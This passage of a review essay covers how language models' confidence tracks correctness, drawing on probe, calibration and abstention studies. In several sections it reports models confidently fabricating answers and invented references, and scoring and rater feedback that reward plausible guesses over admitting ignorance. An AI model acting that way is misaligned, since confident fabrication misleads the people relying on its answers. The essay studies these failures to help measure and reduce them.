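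The strongest evidence for a signal beyond name recognition is still the probe on Bielik's 11B model, because the comparison was limited to famous athletes. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, but Brzezinka calls the result suggestive because the comparison included only nine wrong cases and seven other comparisons were less consistent. In an earlier experiment, Gemma 3's confidence also predicted correctness among equally strong visual stimuli, but that task did not involve recalling facts.

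A cleaner test would keep the name the same and change the question. Researchers could ask a model twenty questions about each of several hundred well-known people and compare its right and wrong answers separately for each person. A signal that depends only on the name would score exactly 0.5 on every person, even if it scored well over the whole set. The questions would also have to be equally common in form, because a model might otherwise rely on questions about birthplaces being easier than those about first coaches. Ferrando and colleagues had several facts for each name in their data, so they could have run a small version of this test on the known-name and missing-information features.

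## Whether a language model's confidence follows correctness in new domains

A probe that detects false claims about famous athletes may be useless for questions about medicine. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), where they studied two kinds of confidence, P(True) and P(IK), short for "I know". P(IK) is the probability that the model can answer a question, which it predicts before answering. Models learned to predict P(IK), and the ability partly carried over to new tasks, but their predictions were less well calibrated there.

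A model could learn different things from such training. It might learn to detect whether it has the answer, which should help on any subject. It might learn which subjects it is good at, which doesn't help on a subject it never trained on. Or it might learn to report how strongly it favours one answer over the others. All three could give good results on ordinary test questions, so good results there don't show which one the model learned.

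### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

To test whether a language model's confidence follows correctness in new domains, Yax and colleagues trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on three sources of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects from physics to law), the medical collection MedMCQA, and 120,000 arithmetic problems they generated. The options in each arithmetic problem usually share the same first and last digits, so a model can't find the right one by estimating its size. For 48,213 × 87, for example, the options might include 4,194,531 and 4,134,231.

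The researchers defined each original model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained the probe and adapters to predict this probability.

The academic and medical tests used subjects that were left out of training: computer science, history and philosophy for the academic test, and ophthalmology, physiology and dermatology for the medical one. The arithmetic test, multiplication by a one-digit number, was much closer to its training data, which included one-digit addition and two-digit multiplication.

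Before training, the models' verbalized confidence barely correlated with their accuracy on the test subjects (0.04 on average). After training, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. This comparison changes both the training and the way confidence was measured, from the models' written statements to a probe. Separating the two effects was hard because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers.

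A correlation of 0.73 doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, because adding 20 percentage points to every confidence score wouldn't change the correlation.

### When a model is consistently wrong

For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical test questions, the probe's confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94), meaning how concentrated the model's answers were, than with accuracy (0.81), even though training targeted only accuracy.

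Four cases show how the two can differ. Each row gives a model's probabilities for options A to D, with A highest or tied for highest.

| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Correct option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0 |

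The model in the second row is almost certain of a wrong answer. Confidence that follows accuracy would be close to zero there, while confidence that follows consistency would be as high as in the first row. Qwen's confidence was far too high on many medical questions where its accuracy was near zero. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was often lower. To predict 1%, it would have had to detect that its top answer was wrong.

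The correlation with accuracy was still 0.81 because the model's consistent answers were often right. The better a model is at a subject, the more often its consistent answers are right, so a test on an easy subject would hardly distinguish consistency from accuracy.

On arithmetic, the pattern reversed, and the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). It must therefore have given low confidence to many answers that were consistent but wrong. This shows that it is possible to predict confident errors, but the model had trained on 108,000 similar problems with known answers and could have learned which kinds of problem it gets wrong.

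The medical and arithmetic figures come from one training run of one model. Across all ten models, the correlation with consistency was on average 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy for the academic and medical questions, and 0.27 lower for arithmetic.

### What carries over to other subjects

Yax and colleagues then tested each trained model on all the datasets. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but followed consistency on academic and medical ones. For models trained on academic or medical questions, confidence followed consistency on every dataset.

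The researchers found the same change at the level of single questions. They measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training questions, and whether confidence was closer to accuracy or to consistency. Confidence was usually closer to accuracy on questions near the training data, and it moved towards consistency as the distance grew. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation between questions.

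The order of learning fits this account. Early in training, confidence followed consistency on all the datasets. On academic and medical questions, confidence later matched accuracy almost perfectly, but only for the training questions. On questions from the test subjects, confidence still followed consistency.

When Yax and colleagues moved the probe from the end of the network, where the model is about to produce its answer probabilities, to the middle, confidence still followed consistency but lost most of its relation to accuracy on arithmetic. The middle layers evidently contain information about how consistent the model's answers will be, so the probe can detect consistency without reading the final layers.

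Yax and colleagues compare the two abilities to knowing oneself from the inside and from the outside. A teacher who has marked a student's arithmetic for a year can predict the next arithmetic mark without asking how sure the student feels, but those marks are little help in predicting how well the student will do on history essays. The teacher can ask how sure the student feels in any subject, but the student may feel sure of something false.

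Suppose a model gives 97% to one option on each of 100 physics questions and 100 ophthalmology questions, and gets 90 right in physics and 60 in ophthalmology. Confidence that follows the model's consistency will be the same in both subjects, even though the model makes four times as many mistakes in ophthalmology. This kind of confidence may still rank answers fairly well within ophthalmology, since the model is probably wrong more often when its probabilities are spread out. But someone has to check a sample of ophthalmology answers to find out how often those with a given score are correct.

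In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Hadas Orgad and colleagues also found that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset generally fail to transfer to others, even though models' activations contain more information about whether an answer is true than the models express. The results of Yax and colleagues suggest comparing any probe that does seem to transfer with output consistency on the new dataset. If the probe performs no better, it may have learned nothing else that is useful there.

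### Consistency is not familiarity

Yax and colleagues measured distance from the data used to train the models' confidence. The models' earlier training data probably included plenty about the test subjects, so the experiment shows what happens to trained confidence on a subject outside the confidence training, but not whether familiar topics make a model more confident.

A model also does not always answer more consistently when the subject is more familiar. It may have read about a disputed question thousands of times and still divide its probability between two answers. If asked which sport an invented athlete plays, it may say football every time, perhaps because most athletes with similar names are footballers.

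To link consistency to familiarity, researchers would need to show that familiar names or topics make a model's answers more concentrated even when the answers are wrong. Ni and colleagues found something close to this with token probabilities on questions about who performed a song. Researchers could run a similar test on consistency by measuring the popularity of each question's subject and checking whether consistency rises with popularity among the questions the model gets wrong. If it did, confidence that follows consistency would also follow familiarity indirectly. Otherwise, the claim that confidence follows familiarity would need other support.

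Human confidence may also depend on consistency. Yax and colleagues cite Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian (2021), who found that people's confidence in a visual judgement reflects how consistently they make it more than how accurate it is. The comparison with language models is loose, because Caziot and Mamassian measured how likely people were to give the same answer again, not how concentrated the probabilities are.

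### What verbalized confidence follows

A trained probe gives one measure of a model's confidence, but most users see only the confidence a model expresses in words. In these small models, verbalized confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy before training. Other experiments suggest what influences it instead.

#### The answer already given

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two 3-billion-parameter models a question, then asked how confident they were in their answer on a scale from 0 to 99. The researchers then replaced a wrong answer in the conversation with a different one and measured the confidence again. For example, when Qwen2.5-3B answered that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect, they tried replacing "architect" with "politician", "political leader", "priest" and "board game".

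One study measured confidence as the difference between the model's logits for high numbers, such as 90, and for low numbers, such as 10. Across many questions where the model had been confident in its own answer, replacing that answer with the true one lowered this difference by 8.5 on average, compared with 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase of similar length. The model was therefore no more confident in the true answer than in the plausible wrong one.

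The researchers chose these questions because inserting the truth sharply lowered the model's confidence. They set aside another group of questions for which inserting the truth raised its confidence. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can depend on the answer the model has committed to, whether or not that answer is true, but it does not show how often this happens.

They also traced the excess confidence to particular parts of each network, mostly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important parts were the same for questions about obscure people and things, exam questions and questions from internet searches. This could help explain overconfidence in new domains, because if the same parts raise confidence whatever the subject, they would keep it too high on subjects the model knows little about.

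Weakening these parts made the models much better calibrated. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA.

| Change to the model | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Moderate weakening (0.5) | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Stronger weakening (0.6) | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Activations replaced by an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Stronger weakening reduced the calibration error by two thirds compared with moderate weakening, but it made the Brier score worse, so it probably made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every answer 20% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.16 if 20% of its answers were right.

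#### Who seems to have given the answer

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on where the answer appears in a conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models an answer to an exam question, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and then asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by an average of 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for labels such as "very high". For stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35.4 for the larger Qwen model.

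The researchers tested all four options for each question, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers presented as its own. A real preference for the answer therefore can't explain the difference, which comes at least partly from the answer's position in the conversation.

They suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence, which improved calibration. But three in four of the answers they tested were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The answers a model actually chose were mostly right, and for those the same change might sometimes make it underconfident.

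The study also measured the effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to follow requests. On the same exam questions, the untuned models' token probabilities had calibration errors of 0.04 to 0.10. After tuning, with the usual chat format, the errors were 0.11 to 0.42, although the models answered more questions correctly. Most of the increase came from the tuning and a smaller part from the format. A chatbot's overconfidence therefore does not come only from its original training text.

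#### Suggestions on subjects the model knows little about

A model can also give high confidence to several answers that can't all be true. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility, and argue that mentioning a claim can make a model more confident in it when the model has little information about the subject.

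In one test on 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B generated up to ten candidate answers per question and judged each one separately using P(True), the probability it assigns to an answer being true. If its confidence were coherent, the total for competing answers would be at most 100%. The total often exceeded 100%, and it was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly than for those it had answered correctly. But on many of the wrongly answered questions the total was close to zero, which suggests that the model's confidence sometimes reflected its lack of knowledge.

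This result complicates the claim that confidence rises with familiarity. If the questions the model answered wrongly tend to be unfamiliar ones, it was more willing to accept suggested answers on unfamiliar subjects. Wang and Stengel-Eskin admit that correctness is a rough measure of knowledge, since a model can guess correctly or hold a firm misconception.

Their remedy is to divide the confidence in an answer by the total for all its competitors:

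$$f_{\text{normalized}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\;\sum_{c} f(c)\right)}$$

Here f(c) is the confidence in candidate c, and the sum includes the original answer c₀. If two birth years get 60% each, dividing by the total of 120% lowers each to 50%, and if ten years get 60% each, each drops to 10%. The full method gives less weight to candidates that repeat or don't contradict the original answer, and averages the result with output consistency.

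The full version had a lower expected calibration error than the best competing method, by 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions. It also did better with ten calls to the model than output consistency alone did with 100. Sampling more answers shows how often the model gives each one, but not whether it would have accepted the alternatives if someone had suggested them.

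### Confidence that points the wrong way

In most of these studies, verbalized confidence is too high or carries little information. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that self-reported confidence was usually higher for inaccurate responses than for accurate ones in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROCs for separating accurate from inaccurate responses were only 0.28 to 0.36.

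The choice of questions probably explains much of the result. Mason and Anand asked about ordinary facts, but also about things that can't be known and things that don't exist, such as a syndrome with an invented name. The models' confidence was moderate on facts they answered correctly and highest on made-up things that sounded plausible.

Suppose a model answers 100 ordinary questions, getting 80 right with 80% confidence in each and 20 wrong with 60% confidence. On another 100 questions, about invented things, it correctly declines to answer 50, with 70% confidence in each reply, and makes up answers to the other 50 with 90% confidence. On the ordinary questions alone, confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. Over the whole set, every correct response has higher confidence than the 20 wrong answers to ordinary questions but lower confidence than the 50 made-up answers, so the AUROC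 is 20/70, or about 0.29. A result like the one Mason and Anand report therefore doesn't mean that confidence is higher for wrong answers than for right ones on every kind of question.

Results from Yax and colleagues support this reading. The models they studied were of similar size, and the correlation between verbalized confidence and accuracy on answerable questions was close to zero rather than clearly negative.

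The kind of confidence also matters. Mason and Anand also measured the entropy of each token's probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours one continuation. Entropy separated grounded answers from fabrications with an AUROC of 0.757. But this signal also reversed for citations, because models produced invented references more fluently than real ones. One would expect this if references have a very familiar form and only their details are hard to recall.

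They also offer a proof that no system can be honest on certain questions if it receives only the question. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest response is to state the conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it doesn't, so a model that behaves identically in both cases can't be right in both. The proof is sound, but it relies on the strong assumption that the model would behave identically. If the study existed, the training text might mention it, and the model would then have different weights and might respond differently. The argument therefore applies best to facts that leave no evidence in the training text, and doesn't rule out useful confidence about the many facts that do.

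### Confidence and the decision to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that confidence tracked correctness much better in a larger model. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten to have four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, and its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. However, the raw probabilities were far too extreme, and they had to divide the logits by 4.1 to calibrate them.

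Gemma 3 27B reached an AUROC of only 0.62 on the same task. It may have given the wrong options unusually high confidence because a smaller Gemma model had written them. The gap between 0.90 and 0.62 on the same questions shows that AUROC depends heavily on the model.

When GPT-4o was allowed to decline questions, it declined 56.6% of them. Its token-probability confidence from the first round was a better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty was. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

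But this behaviour used only part of the available information. GPT-4o got 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer right, barely more than its 63.7% on all of them. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal spread, a signal with an AUROC of 0.90 could have selected the same number of questions with about 94% right. GPT-4o also changed some of its answers in the second round. The instructions falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, so its decisions to decline did not depend only on its confidence in its answers.

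Kumaran and colleagues showed that Gemma's confidence can causally affect whether it declines a question. They steered the model with the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest.

Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the change affected only which questions Gemma answered, it would have got about 51% of the extra ones right. When extremely cautious, Gemma therefore withheld many answers that were nearly as likely to be right as the ones it gave, as expected from an AUROC of 0.62. A model can use its confidence to decide when to answer even if that confidence is a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct.

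All four models in the main analysis also used something like verbalized confidence. Their stated confidence in an answer helped to predict whether they would decline the question, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than those probabilities did. In Gemma, activations just before the answer contained information about both kinds of confidence. But they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, so the researchers found no sign of hidden knowledge of correctness there. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which declined only 4% of the questions.

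### Why guessing can pay

How people score models may be part of the reason they answer when they don't know. In the paper behind *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing because they give no credit for declining. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

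If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a blank, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

The table shows how much the scoring rule matters by comparing GPT-4o's points per 100 questions when it had to answer all of them and when it could decline.

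| Penalty for a wrong answer | Had to answer | Could decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 63.7 | 30.0 |
| 1 point | 27.4 | 16.6 |
| 3 points | −45.2 | −10.2 |

Under ordinary scoring, the cautious version scores less than half as high as the other. It scores higher only when the penalty for an error is more than about 1.5 points. A developer choosing by accuracy alone would pick the version that makes 36.3 errors per 100 questions over the one that makes 13.4.

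Feedback from raters can create the same incentive. If a rater can't check whether an obscure claim is true, a correct answer and a convincing made-up one get the same reward. Mason and Anand describe this as a limit on what training with such feedback can teach, and note that raters tend to prefer a plausible answer to no answer.

Better scoring doesn't solve the problem of new domains by itself. A model that assigns its answers a 90% chance of being right will keep answering under a 75% confidence threshold, even on a subject where only 60% of its answers are right.

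### Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can also more directly change how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Katie Kang and colleagues found that as questions become less familiar, a language model's responses drift towards a default, much as classifiers drift towards a constant answer. They also found that this default depends on the unfamiliar examples used in fine-tuning.

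If a model is fine-tuned on biographies of people who don't appear in its pretraining data, it can't predict the details from what it has already learned. The best it can learn is to write a plausible biography whenever a name is unfamiliar. If developers replace those biographies with "I don't know", the model can learn to decline unfamiliar names instead. Its response to an unfamiliar question may therefore be cautious or confidently wrong, depending on how the fine-tuning data answer such questions.

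This explains how two models with equally good signals of unfamiliarity can behave differently, as Bielik and Gemma did when asked about invented athletes. But it works only to the extent that the model represents the question as unfamiliar. Training a model to decline questions about unfamiliar names may not help when it is asked which paper Andrej Karpathy wrote, because his name is familiar.

### The newest models

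Most of these experiments used small open models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The frontier models of late 2026 may do better, but there is little evidence on their confidence in new domains. Meyer and colleagues reported good results for two recent models, but only on a small set of trivia questions, and *ConfidenceBench* reported less encouraging results.

Mason and Anand point out that early commercial systems provided token probabilities, while many recent reasoning models provide only text. From text alone, outside researchers can study verbalized confidence and the consistency of repeated answers, but they can't check whether the model's internals contained better information.

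A single calibration score for a new model would not show whether its confidence follows correctness in new domains. Developers could publish accuracy and confidence for each subject, including subjects left out of any confidence training. They could also report how often the model was wrong when it gave the same answer every time it was asked. Questions about invented things could be included and scored separately, so that good performance on ordinary questions doesn't hide a tendency to make up answers.
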